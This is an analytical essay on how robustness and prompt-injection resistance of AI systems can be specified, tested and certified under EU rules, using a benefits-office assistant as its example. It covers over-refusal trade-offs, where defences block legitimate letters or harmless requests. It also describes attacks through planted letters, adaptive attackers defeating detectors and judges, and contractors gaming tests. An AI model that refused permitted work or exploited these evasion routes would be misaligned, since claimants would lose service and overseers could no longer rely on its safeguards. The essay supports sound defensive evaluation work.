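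EN 304 223 applies to deployed AI systems generally, so it covers the email agent that the EU's high-risk list is likely to miss. It requires developers to test a system's security before releasing it, and the organisation that operates the system to test it again before putting it into use. At the benefits office, the second test would catch a weakness that appears only when the assistant processes real case files.

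The standard separates what firms "shall" do from what they "should" do. It encourages them to use independent testers, but it requires each organisation that develops or operates a system to publish a policy explaining how outsiders can report weaknesses. Firms must also re-run their evaluations of the models they use and treat a major update as a new release. This requirement is clearer than "consistently throughout their lifecycle", although a firm can still dispute whether an update is major.

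Nearly all of these duties concern process, so a firm could carry out every test on time, record that most of the attacks succeeded, and then argue about how much it had to fix. Security World Market's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* quotes Scott Cadzow, the chair of ETSI's committee, as saying that organisations "can have full confidence" in resilient AI systems as a result of the framework. CEN-CENELEC's disclaimer more accurately describes what either document can do.

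EN 304 223 is voluntary and is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following it gives the contractor no legal presumption of compliance. Woolslayer nevertheless expects it to influence audits and purchasing. EN 304 223 is the better document for a benefits office to put in a tender if it wants to buy an assistant before the CEN-CENELEC standard is ready, provided the office adds its own pass mark.

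### Vague words against fixed numbers

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that Article 15 is too vague to apply because it contains no metrics, parameters or thresholds. According to the paper, a robustness requirement must specify which part of the system's performance must stay stable and which disturbances it must withstand. Both depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

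They illustrate this with two published studies of image classifiers in medicine. One team looked for kidney cancer in tissue slides and tested its classifier against six kinds of attack at three strengths each. The other looked for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, training on images from a Chinese hospital and testing on American ones, with no attacker involved. Both teams used the same family of neural network and measured "robustness", but neither result shows how well a classifier would handle the danger the other team tested.

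The comparison shows that one test cannot serve every product, but neither it nor Tamponi and colleagues provide evidence that providers exploit the vagueness or that more detailed standards lead to safer systems. Their worry about "superficial compliance" is still plausible, because the substandard operators the requirement is meant to improve are the most likely to decide that whatever they already do is appropriate. According to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Commission accepted in its impact assessment that firms would have to make their products work anyway, and justified the rule as a way to make substandard operators improve.

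A numerical threshold, the obvious remedy, would go out of date. Tamponi and colleagues themselves warn that benchmarks, the shared tests on which such thresholds rest, can become obsolete within months. If CEN-CENELEC had written a threshold into their draft in May 2026, it would be nineteen months old when the high-risk duties begin. General wording lasts longer. For example, Article 15(5) never mentions prompt injection, but its phrase "alter their ... outputs" covers it well enough.

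Contractors can also game a numerical limit. Suppose a rule allows planted letters to succeed 1% of the time and the regulator publishes its 500 test letters. A contractor can train a filter to recognise those 500 and reduce the measured success rate to zero, without making the assistant any harder to attack with a new letter. Keeping the letters secret helps, but the average can still mislead. A 1% limit permits five successes in 500, so the assistant would pass even if all five used one wording that works on any claim.

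Even when the successes are scattered at random, a 1% success rate per letter adds up over repeated attempts. The attacker in the earlier threat model can send twenty letters a month. By the formula given there, the chance that at least one works that month is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. To bring that down to 1%, the success rate per letter would have to be about one in 2,000, and a test with 500 letters is far too small to demonstrate it.

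Each side is right about the flaws in the other's preferred wording, so the useful question is where in the system of rules to put the detail. Tamponi and colleagues propose dividing it into layers. General standards would set the principles and vocabulary, field-specific standards would identify the relevant risks, and the standards bodies would keep a repository of recommended tests that they could update quickly. Providers could propose new methods for the repository.

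The layers are a good idea, and the Commission's original request to the standards bodies already called for a range of technical options, with guidance on choosing among them. The repository needs more care than Tamponi and colleagues give it. Providers have an interest in proposing tests that their own products pass, and they can train those products against any attack tests that are public. An independent body should choose the tests and keep some of them secret.

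Moving the detail from the statute into standards also makes it harder for the public to read. Tamponi and colleagues note that copyright restricts access to standards, and the German edition of the prEN 18282 draft costs at least €149.80. A contractor can easily afford that, but the price may deter a claimants' advice centre that wants to know what protection its clients can expect. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, addressed the related problem of how the standards bodies draft their standards.

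### Three clauses for the benefits assistant

The benefits office could put a requirement of each kind in its contract. In general words, it might read:

> The contractor shall ensure that the assistant resists attempts by any person to make it draft a change that office rules forbid or disclose information that the person is not allowed to see. The level of resistance shall be appropriate to the harm a claimant could suffer.

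This wording covers the landlord, the claimant and the supplier's employee, and it ties "appropriate" to the claimant's loss instead of the contractor's costs. The contractor can evade it by doing little and waiting, because nobody will test the meaning of "appropriate" until a claimant has lost money and someone has traced the loss to a letter. The contractor will then produce an expert to testify, perhaps correctly, that no assistant on the market would have done better.

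A process clause gives the office something to check before launch:

> People who did not build the assistant shall attack it through the chat window, incoming letters and the guidance store before launch, and before any change to the model, instructions, tools, filters or sources of guidance takes effect. The contractor shall record every attempt, correct each weakness found or explain in writing why it has not, and give the office the full record.

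The contractor could hire two inexperienced testers for an afternoon and report that they found nothing. It could also explain every weakness without fixing any, or let the model's supplier change the model without notice. The office can make these loopholes harder to use by choosing the attackers itself, setting a minimum number of days for testing and reserving the right to reject an explanation. The contractor also needs its supplier to promise advance notice of new versions, or it won't be able to keep its own promises to the office.

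The numerical clause is the most precise:

> A tester chosen by the office shall send the assistant 500 planted letters that the contractor has not seen. No more than five may produce the draft change the attacker wanted. The tester shall try each successful wording on twenty other case files, and the assistant fails if any wording succeeds on more than one of them. The assistant shall also draft correctly from at least 475 of 500 ordinary letters.

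The retrial deals with the single wording that always works. Without the last sentence, an assistant that refused to read any letters would get a perfect score. A contractor could still tighten the filters for the week of the test and relax them afterwards, when caseworkers complain about delays. If the 500 ordinary letters include few from claimants who write in a second language, the contractor could also tune the assistant to reject letters in unusual English, which would stop many attacks but turn those claimants away. The office should therefore test the version in daily use, without notice, and draw the ordinary letters from its real post.

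The office should use all three clauses and revise the numbers every year. The contract should also state that passing the numerical test does not fulfill the general duty. Otherwise, a contractor that learned of a new attack the day after passing could leave the weakness unfixed until the next test.

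## Testing whether a system meets the requirement

A pass mark such as five successes in 500 letters means little until the office and the contractor agree on how to run the test. Before the first attack is sent, both sides should write down the version under test, the forbidden outcomes, what the attacker may do, how many tries the attacker gets, who or what judges success, and the pass mark. If they leave any of these open until they have the results, each side can choose the interpretation that favors it.

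### The version, the forbidden outcomes and the attacker

The version covers everything that affects the assistant's behaviour, including its instructions, tools, filters and settings. These can greatly change how often attacks succeed. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts at prompt injection against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. A contractor could truthfully quote the 0% result to the benefits office, although it is almost no evidence of how an assistant that reads letters would perform.

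A system can also contain models not named on its label. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, when a classifier blocks a request, an older model may answer it instead. If the contractor's supplier has a similar arrangement, the test record should identify both models.

The forbidden outcomes should be worded so that two people would apply them in the same way. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined ten prompts that earlier researchers had used to test whether chatbots would break OpenAI's rules on political activities. They found that answering would clearly break the rules for one prompt and clearly would not for two, while the other seven were borderline. A high attack success rate on those prompts is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot is unsafe. For the benefits assistant, a usable definition might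 be "the draft changes a payee, an amount or an end date without grounds in the case file".

The threat model already describes the attacker's access and budget, but not whether the attacker may adapt. A static test uses a fixed list of attacks, while an adaptive attacker studies the defence and revises the attacks. Adaptive attacks have defeated many defences that passed static tests. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a detector that screens web pages before an agent reads them blocked 94.5% of the original attack pages. But an automated attacker with up to 64 tries per task still succeeded on 84% of 1,024 tasks, compared with 94% without the detector. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the attack success rate against one defence, SnapGuard, rose from 15.9% to 80.6% once the attacker adapted.

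Some defences hold up. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. It eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. But in 15,000 attacks, it got nothing past a filter, written in ordinary program code, that checked each reply for secrets. A secret is easier to recognise than a wrong benefit decision, so the office shouldn't expect a filter to work as well on drafts.

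Fixed lists of attacks are still worth running because they are cheap and show whether an update has reopened an old weakness. But they make a poor final test. OpenAI reports in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models have already saturated the commonly used robustness tests. The office should use a fixed list to reject weak bids early and then pay testers who know the defences to write new attacks on the complete assistant.

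### Success per attempt and per task

"Attack success rate" can mean two things. The rate per attempt is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. The rate per task is the number of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded, divided by all tasks attacked. Suppose testers try 50 planted letters on each of ten case files, and five letters work, each on a different file. The success rate is 1% per attempt and 50% per task.

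Public competitions show gaps of this kind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers one in which nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models, and roughly 3.4% succeeded. Yet when the organisers ran a selected set of the attacks, they elicited almost every forbidden behaviour from most models within ten queries. Those models are now old, but *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition, which involved the British and American government AI institutes. Participants successfully attacked all 13 models, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%.

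Even the rate per attempt depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants in the later competition could try an attack and look at the response before submitting it for judging. They made 271,588 tries and submitted 67,634 of them, with 8,648 successes. The success rate was 3.2% of all tries, or 12.8% of submissions.

Even researchers can make the mistake of comparing success rates based on different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported 89% success for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. The first figure counted a success if at least one of 392 responses was harmful, while the second allowed only one response. They then gave an old model, Llama 2 7B, a set of harmful requests 50 times each, with no jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success.

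The office should ask for both rates. The rate per task matters more to claimants because each task is one person's case. NIST likewise recommends repeating attacks and checking the results for individual tasks as well as the average.

### What a clean result proves

Without a mathematical guarantee, a test only samples the possible attacks. Suppose 300 planted letters all fail. If each letter independently had a 1% chance of working, the chance of no successes would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The office can therefore be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%. In general, after n independent attempts with no successes, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

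A rate of 1% is not very reassuring for a busy system. The earlier formula for repeated tries gives a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attacks succeeds at that rate, and 100 attacks would be only 0.2% of the assistant's daily traffic. An assistant with a perfect score on 300 letters might therefore still let an attack through on most days. Its true rate might also be far below 1%, and the test cannot distinguish the two cases.

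The attacker in the office's threat model can send 1,000 chat messages a month. To keep that attacker's chance of succeeding even once in a month at 1%, the success rate per message would have to be about one in 100,000. Showing this would take about 300,000 independent attempts without a success, as many messages as the assistant normally receives in six days. A public challenge described by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, gives a rough idea of the cost. People emailed an AI assistant to try to make it leak a secret, and nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts, which cost $500 in model fees. At the same price, 300,000 attempts would cost $25,000.

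By the same arithmetic, the office's numerical clause, which allows five successes in 500 letters, is flawed. An assistant with a true rate of 2%, twice the intended limit, would pass about one time in fifteen. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the office could allow only one success, but then an assistant with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would fail about 70% of the time. The office can be both strict and fair to the contractor only if it uses a larger test.

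### Why tries are rarely independent

Testers tend to produce attacks in families, by rewording a few basic letters. If one version fails, the others in its family probably will too, so 500 such letters provide less information than 500 independent ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a standard correction from survey statistics. The effective number of tries is n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ], where n is the number of letters, m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 500 letters in families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4 and the effective number is about 147. If all 500 fail, the upper bound on the success rate is then roughly 2%, instead of 0.6%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends that testers also report an interval from a model of the dependence.

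Adaptive testing makes the problem worse, because an expert who sends a hundred messages, adjusting each to the last reply, has run one trial by Kaur's count. The results of the 15,000 attacks on the output filter and the 6,000 attempts in the email challenge are encouraging, but neither set amounts to thousands of independent trials.

The formula can also overstate what a persistent attacker achieves. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each try had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. Some of the tasks were probably easy to attack and others nearly impossible, so extra tries on the hard ones achieved little. The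 office should therefore run the full number of tries in its threat model rather than extrapolate from single attempts.

For a skilled attacker, it makes sense to count whole campaigns, each by a different tester starting afresh. Campaigns are expensive, and twenty failed ones would show only that fewer than about 14% succeed. But failed campaigns can still be strong evidence if the testers are good. In Kaur's illustration, a team's campaigns break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign by that team divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. A fixed test of rare failures might need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence.

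If the testers rarely break any system, their failure to break the assistant is weak evidence that it meets the requirement. The office can check their ability by having the contractor supply a second copy of the assistant with its defences removed, hiding from the testers which copy is which, and seeing whether they can break the weakened one.

### Errors by the judge

Someone has to decide whether each try succeeded. With thousands of tries, testers usually give this job to another language model, whose mistakes change the score in a predictable way. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula:

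> measured rate = (true rate × share of successes the judge recognises) + ((1 − true rate) × share of failures it wrongly flags)

When successful attacks are rare, a judge's false alarms can outnumber them even if it wrongly flags only a small share of failed attacks. Suppose 0.5% of attacks on an assistant succeed, and the judge recognises 90% of these but wrongly flags 2% of failed ones. The measured rate is 0.45% + 1.99%, or about 2.4%, so the assistant fails a 1% limit that it actually meets. If the judge instead raises no false alarms but misses half the successes, an assistant with a true rate of 1.8% scores 0.9% and passes.

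Two systems with the same true rate can get different scores from a judge whose overall accuracy is the same on both, if it makes different kinds of mistake on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but one system scores 60% and the other 46%. Testers can solve the formula for the true rate only if they have measured the judge's errors on the system and attacks being tested.

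The automatic judges used to decide whether an attack succeeded can make large errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers attacked four open models and collected 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. Human labellers agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. Four other judges tested on the labelled responses did only slightly better than a coin flip on average. Because the sample contains only responses that one judge had already flagged, it probably makes judges look worse than they would on a full set of results. It also can't be used to estimate how many successful attacks the first judge missed.

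The benefits office has an easier task than someone deciding whether an essay is harmful, because a short program can compare the payee, amount and dates in a draft with the correct ones. Dziemian and colleagues used code in 39 of their 41 scenarios to check whether the agent had taken the forbidden action. In most of these, they added a model judge to decide whether the agent's reply concealed what had happened. For the assistant, people should review a random sample of verdicts, including those where the program recorded the attack as a failure.

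The judge should not treat completion of the user's task as a sign of safety. In *BrowseSafe++*, the agent also completed the user's legitimate task in 182 of 194 successful attacks that changed the state of a system. A caseworker could see that an address was changed correctly and miss an unauthorised change of bank account.

### The cost of breaking a system

A success rate doesn't account for differences in how much computation each query takes. In *Risk Under Pressure* (June 2026), Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues measured the computation behind each attack. They tested ten open models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on harmful requests from two public benchmarks, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. They used gradient-based, iterative refinement and template-based attacks, each with up to ten queries per request.

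The results were plotted as risk-compute curves. As the query budget grows, each curve shows the average computation spent per request on the horizontal axis and the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded so far on the vertical axis. "Compute to 50% risk" is the average computation at which that share first reaches half, or infinity if it never does within the budget.

Models with similar success rates can differ widely on this measure, as these HarmBench results from Ehghaghi and colleagues show:

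| Attack family | Model | Success within ten queries | Compute to 50% risk (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative refinement | Tulu3 8B, before safety training | 100% | 11.2 |
| Iterative refinement | Qwen2.5 7B | 97% | 38.9 |
| Iterative refinement | Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 75% | 44.8 |
| Iterative refinement | Tulu3 8B, after preference training | 75% | 79.9 |
| Template-based | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99% | 8.2 |
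| Template-based | Qwen2.5 7B | 94% | 22.8 |
| Gradient-based | Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 67% | 189.0 |
| Gradient-based | Qwen2.5 7B | 73% | 399.7 |

Of two models subjected to gradient-based attacks, the one with the higher attack success rate took twice as much computation to break. A buyer who compared only attack success rates would choose the model that took less computation to break.

Some of these gaps reflect the models' size more than their resistance to attack. The measure includes the computation needed to run both the target and the judge, so a larger model takes more computation to attack even if the attacks succeed just as easily. Someone typing into the office's chat window pays for neither, because the office pays to run the assistant. For a deployed system, the effort of an attack is better measured in money and time than in computing operations.

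The absolute costs were tiny. A gradient-based run of 200 requests took three to ten hours on one graphics card, or at most three minutes per request. If the card rents for a dollar an hour, each request costs at most five cents. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested small models rather than the largest commercial ones, did not use attacks that adapt to a defence, and relied on an automatic judge.

Within one model, the resources needed for an attack varied about fivefold between categories of harm, so an average can hide a category that is much easier to attack. Later training sometimes undid earlier gains in robustness. Template-based attacks on Tulu3 succeeded on 50% of requests after its first round of instruction training, but on 90% after its last. A new version therefore needs a new test even when its provider describes it as an improvement. Gradient-based attacks prepared on a very small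 open model also worked on 15% of requests against a larger one from the same family, so keeping a model's weights secret does not rule out this kind of attack.

A law could in principle require that breaking a system cost at least a certain amount. Computer security has long rated defences by the effort needed to defeat them. The idea suits the benefits office because few people would spend $1,000 to gain a $300 payment.

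No test can establish the minimum cost of an attack. If a tester breaks the assistant for $200, the office knows that an attack costs at most $200. If the tester spends $1,000 and fails, somebody else may still know how to do it for $50. The cost per victim also falls when an attack is reused. A wording that took $1,000 to find costs $10 per claim if it works on a hundred claims.

The cost of attacking a system also falls over time. If the price of a given attack halved every year, an assistant that cost $1,000 to break at launch would cost $250 to break two years later, even if the assistant hadn't changed. Automation tends to lower the cost. OpenAI trained its GPT-Red model to find weaknesses at a scale that human testers could not match, and attackers will presumably get similar tools.

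A law can more sensibly set a minimum effort for the test. It could require testers to spend at least the budget in the threat model, use the best tools on sale at the time, and report the cheapest attack that worked. The agency that sets the budget could also require a retest when prices drop sharply. The contractor would then have to show that a well-funded attempt had recently failed, which a test can show.

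### Counting the useful work lost

The office's numerical clause already includes ordinary letters, so the assistant cannot pass by rejecting everything. Every robustness score needs to be reported with a measure of how well the system handles ordinary inputs, taken from the same version with the same settings.

Anthropic's system card reports both how often its models refuse malicious coding requests and how often they help with legitimate ones. Anthropic tested each model ten times on each of 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate ones, many of them on sensitive security work. Claude Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the legitimate ones. Claude Opus 5 refused only 83.6% but helped with 99.7%. Refusal rates alone would make Mythos 5.1 look like the clear choice, even though it helped with slightly fewer legitimate requests. Anthropic also acknowledges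 that the classifiers around Fable 5.1 will still block some harmless requests because it chose a wide safety margin.

The benefits office's draft contract requires correct drafts for 475 of 500 ordinary letters, which allows a 5% failure rate. If conversations went wrong at the same rate, 2,500 a day would fail, probably many more than any attacker would affect. Some of those failures would take up two minutes of a caseworker's time, while others would delay someone's rent payment.

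The defences would not cause all of these failures. To find out how many they do cause, the tester should run the same ordinary letters with the defences switched off. If the assistant then drafts 490 of the 500 correctly, the defences account for 15 of the 25 failures, or 3% of all letters. At 50,000 conversations a day, that would be 1,500 failures a day. The office can then judge whether a filter's protection justifies the failures it causes, or whether a less disruptive measure, such as a second approval for any draft that stops a payment, would protect claimants as well.

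A test with no failures has the same statistical limits whether it covers ordinary work or attacks. Mythos 5.1 refused none of 300 harmless questions about elections in Anthropic's tests, which is consistent with a true refusal rate of up to about 1%. The office should therefore require raw counts for both kinds of test, with separate figures for claimants who write in a second language. Developers seldom publish these counts. Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures for leading models and found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and tests.

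## What mathematical guarantees can and cannot certify

Even if a system passes every test, someone else may still find an attack that works. A mathematical proof can rule out such attacks, but only for a limited set of inputs. A system has certified robustness on an input if someone has proved that its output stays the same for every variant of that input in a stated set. "Certified" here means proved, not approved by a certification body.

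At the benefits office, the easiest system to certify is the small classifier that sorts letters by urgency, because it has only a few possible outputs. Suppose a claimant writes "Please could you tell me when my next payment arrives", and the classifier labels the letter routine. If an attacker can keep each of the ten words or swap it for any of five near-synonyms, there are 6^10, or about 60 million, versions of the letter. A tester could try them all, but longer texts have too many versions to test. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) used film reviews with a median of 10^31 versions each.

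### Covering a set without listing it

Interval bounds, the older of two main methods, calculate the most extreme result any version could produce. Suppose a simple classifier gives every word an urgency score, adds up the scores and marks a letter urgent if the total exceeds 5. The contractor looks up the highest score among the six options for each word. If those ten scores add up to 4, none of the 60 million versions can exceed 5, and the contractor has shown this with 60 look-ups.

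A neural network turns each word into a list of numbers and transforms those numbers layer by layer. Jia and colleagues find the lowest and highest value each number can take across the permitted words, then calculate the range of possible values after each layer. If the label stays the same even at the worst end of the final range, this proves that it stays the same for every permitted version of the text, without testing each one separately.

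The ranges also include combinations of numbers that match no real word, so the method may fail to certify a letter that is safe. Jia and colleagues reduced this problem by training their networks to keep the ranges narrow. Their models classified 75% of film reviews correctly even when an attacker chose the words, compared with 8% for ordinary models and 35% for models trained on extra altered examples. But the ranges widen with every layer, and *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reported that they were too wide to use on BERT, a language model far smaller than today's chatbots.

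### Voting over random copies

Randomised smoothing doesn't require access to the network's internals. The system makes many randomly altered copies of an input, runs the classifier on each and returns the most common label. A small change to the input barely affects the mix of random copies, so it can change only a limited share of the labels.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee of this kind for images with random noise. The winning label cannot change if the attacker's total change to the image is smaller than

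> R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the amount of noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the winner's share of the votes, p₂ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ at 0.5 and shares of 99% and 1%, R is about 1.16. A change of size 1 could alter one pixel by the full brightness range or 1,000 pixels slightly.

Nobody can add a little noise to a word, so Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, swapped words at random instead. Each word has a list of possible replacements, and the lists for two synonyms overlap. Let q be the smallest share of a word's list that also appears in the list of any of its synonyms. If the attacker may change all ten words of the letter, any label's share of the votes can move by at most

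> Q = 1 − (q₁ × q₂ × … × q₁₀)

The label is safe if the winner leads by more than 2Q, because at worst the winner loses Q and the runner-up gains Q. With an overlap of 98% for every word, Q is about 0.18, so the winner needs a lead of 37 percentage points. If 90% of the random copies are labeled routine and 10% urgent, the lead is 80 points and the label holds for all 60 million versions. But with the same overlap, no letter of more than 34 words could be certified, because the required lead would exceed 100 points. Ye and colleagues avoid this limit by drawing the lists from whole clusters of linked synonyms, which makes many of the lists identical.

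The guarantee holds only if the attacker stays within the synonym table and the synonym lists are the same length. The office must also use the voting version of the classifier, since the proof does not cover the original. Because the vote shares are estimated from a sample, the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99%.

Using BERT, Ye and colleagues obtained correct and certified labels for 87% of film reviews. An earlier attack had reduced an ordinary BERT classifier's accuracy from 91% to 20%. With a simpler network, they could certify only 25% of Amazon reviews. More randomness also reduces accuracy. When they lengthened the replacement lists from 100 words to 1,000, accuracy on unaltered film reviews fell from 88% to 68%.

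Guarantees based on synonym tables do not cover attackers who add or remove words. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) covers insertions, deletions and substitutions by deleting random parts of the text, removing more from longer texts. In tests on four tasks, including spam detection, it raised the average number of covered edits by more than 50% compared with earlier methods, while accuracy on unaltered text fell by at most two points. It also raised the number of covered variants by up to 30 orders of magnitude, but this corresponds to only about five more edits in a text of 200 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, because each additional edit multiplies the number of variants by roughly a million.

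The method used 1,000 random copies to classify each text and 4,000 to certify it. If the office received 10,000 letters a day and wanted a guarantee for each, the classifier would have to run 50 million times a day. That may be practical for a small classifier but hardly for a large language model.

### Erasing text and checking what remains

A chatbot's user can add a long string of nonsense to a forbidden request, so guarantees for small edits are of little use. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check to address this. The method requires a safety filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe.

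Suppose a claimant asks for a neighbour's case file and appends up to 20 tokens of nonsense to confuse the filter. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the whole message, then on the message without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. It blocks the message if the filter flags any of these 21 versions. One version must be the original request without the nonsense, so if the filter would flag that request on its own, erase-and-check will block the message whatever nonsense the claimant added.

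The method therefore detects disguised requests at least as often as the filter detects plain ones. In the experiments, a filter built on Llama 2 recognised 92% of 520 plain harmful prompts, and a smaller trained classifier recognised all 120 in its test set. These percentages are also the minimum detection rates for disguised versions within the limit, and establishing them doesn't require testing any attacks.

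However, the guarantee depends on the filter's accuracy, and nobody has proved that the filter recognises harmful requests. By the sampling formula used for clean test results, a filter that catches all 120 test prompts could still have a miss rate of up to about 2.5%. More importantly, erase-and-check guarantees protection against nonsense added to a request, but an attacker can reword the request instead, and the filter may not recognise the new version.

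Wider guarantees also need far more computation. If the nonsense can appear as one block anywhere in the message, the number of checks is roughly the message length times the block length. The smaller filter ran these checks in 0.3 seconds per prompt, even for blocks of 30 tokens. If the attacker can scatter tokens throughout the message, the system must try every combination of deletions, which took 28 seconds per prompt on average for six scattered tokens. At that rate, checking one message from each of the assistant's 50,000 daily conversations would keep 17 graphics cards busy all day. Longer messages would need far more time, because there are about 1.3 billion ways to delete up to six tokens from a message of 100.

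Each extra check adds a chance of blocking an innocent message. With the smaller filter, checking for inserted blocks raised false alarms on safe prompts from zero to 1.7%, or two out of 120. The same rate would block more than 800 of the assistant's conversations a day. Kumar and colleagues offer faster versions that check only some of the deletions. One detected over 90% of disguised prompts after checking 30% of the possible deletions, but it provides no mathematical guarantee.

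### Guarantees for chatbots in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has applied smoothing to larger models, but the guarantees still cover only small changes. An instruction planted in a landlord's letter could easily be 40 tokens long. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certified a safety detector built on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 changed tokens, and one built on Llama 3 against an average of 6.41 when the attacker could change only tokens at the end.

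*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats the developer's instructions as fixed and guarantees robustness to a limited number of changed tokens in the rest of the prompt. This would suit the benefits assistant, since letter-writers cannot edit the contractor's instructions. The method reduced the success rate of one family of attacks from 84.2% to 1.2% and kept 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless requests. A contractor should not present the 1.2% as part of the proof, because it is a test result.

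Other variants allow more kinds of models or edits. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) describes a defence that works on closed models using only queries, and *CluCERT* (2025) randomly replaces words with others close in meaning.

Conversations weaken these guarantees further. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a system with at least a 95% chance of staying safe in each turn under attack. Multiplying these chances gives a guaranteed minimum chance of staying safe of 60% over ten turns, 36% over twenty and 8% over fifty. The paper obtains higher minimums by assuming that conversations mostly stay within a few regions and drift slowly towards unsafe ones. In one worked example, this raises the minimum over twenty turns from 12% to 24%, which is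 still far too low for a benefits office.

Liu and colleagues also estimate the quantities behind their assumptions by sampling, so the results depend partly on measurement. In their main experiments, an attacker could make five character edits per message. They also tried attacks that escalate gradually over a conversation, and the models stayed safe more often than the calculated minimum. However, they state that the formal guarantee does not cover such attacks.

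### What ISO/IEC 24029 standardises

The ISO/IEC 24029 series sets out how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report surveying the methods. Part 2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is a full standard for formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs about a system's behaviour. Part 3, on statistical methods, was still unpublished in June 2026, although ISO/IEC had closed voting on the draft.

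Under the 2023 standard, an assessor describes the system mathematically, states the requirement and applies a proof method. The method may produce a proof, a counterexample or no conclusive result. The requirement most relevant to the letter classifier is a "stability criterion", which requires a decision to hold for every input in a defined domain. The assessor must define that domain by clear attributes, such as a maximum sentence length.

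ISO/IEC also distinguish local from global guarantees. A local guarantee covers variants of one sample input, while a global one covers all possible inputs. Most of the results above are local. If the contractor certifies 500 sample letters, the proofs do not cover a letter that arrives the next day unless the system repeats the calculation for that letter.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series mainly covers method, so a contractor could follow it and still prove very little. The statistical draft that ISO/IEC circulated in December 2025 requires developers to define and justify thresholds, which leaves the choice of thresholds to them. A buyer who asks only for "an assessment under ISO/IEC 24029" could receive a valid proof that changing one letter in the input does not change the output.

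The proof software can also be wrong. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) notes that the SoundnessBench benchmark exposed bugs in three established verification tools. A contract should therefore name the tool and version behind a proof, so that the office can have the proof rechecked if someone finds a bug.

### Why proofs suit the classifier better than the assistant

For the letter classifier, "unchanged" has an obvious meaning because the label is either routine or urgent. The meaning is less obvious for the assistant, which writes drafts, because two correct drafts can use different words. The contractor could instead prove a property of the payee, amount and dates, but would still have to define the set of inputs.

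There is no agreed definition of the set of harmful paraphrases. The office and the contractor can inspect a synonym table because it is a finite list, but a planted instruction can be blunt, polite, in another language or spread over three paragraphs, and people may disagree about whether a sentence is an instruction at all. ISO/IEC give valid English sentences as an example of an unbounded set. A length limit makes the set finite but still far too large to check, and it does not help anyone decide which sentences are harmful. Huang and colleagues accept that counting edits is only a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

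The number of edits is an unreliable measure of how much a text's meaning has changed. Adding one "not" can reverse the meaning of a letter, in which case the system should change its answer, while rewriting a whole sentence can leave its request unchanged. Chen and colleagues point out that adding twenty tokens can turn a harmful request into a safe one. A guarantee that the label never changes under any addition of that length would therefore require the system to mislabel some requests.

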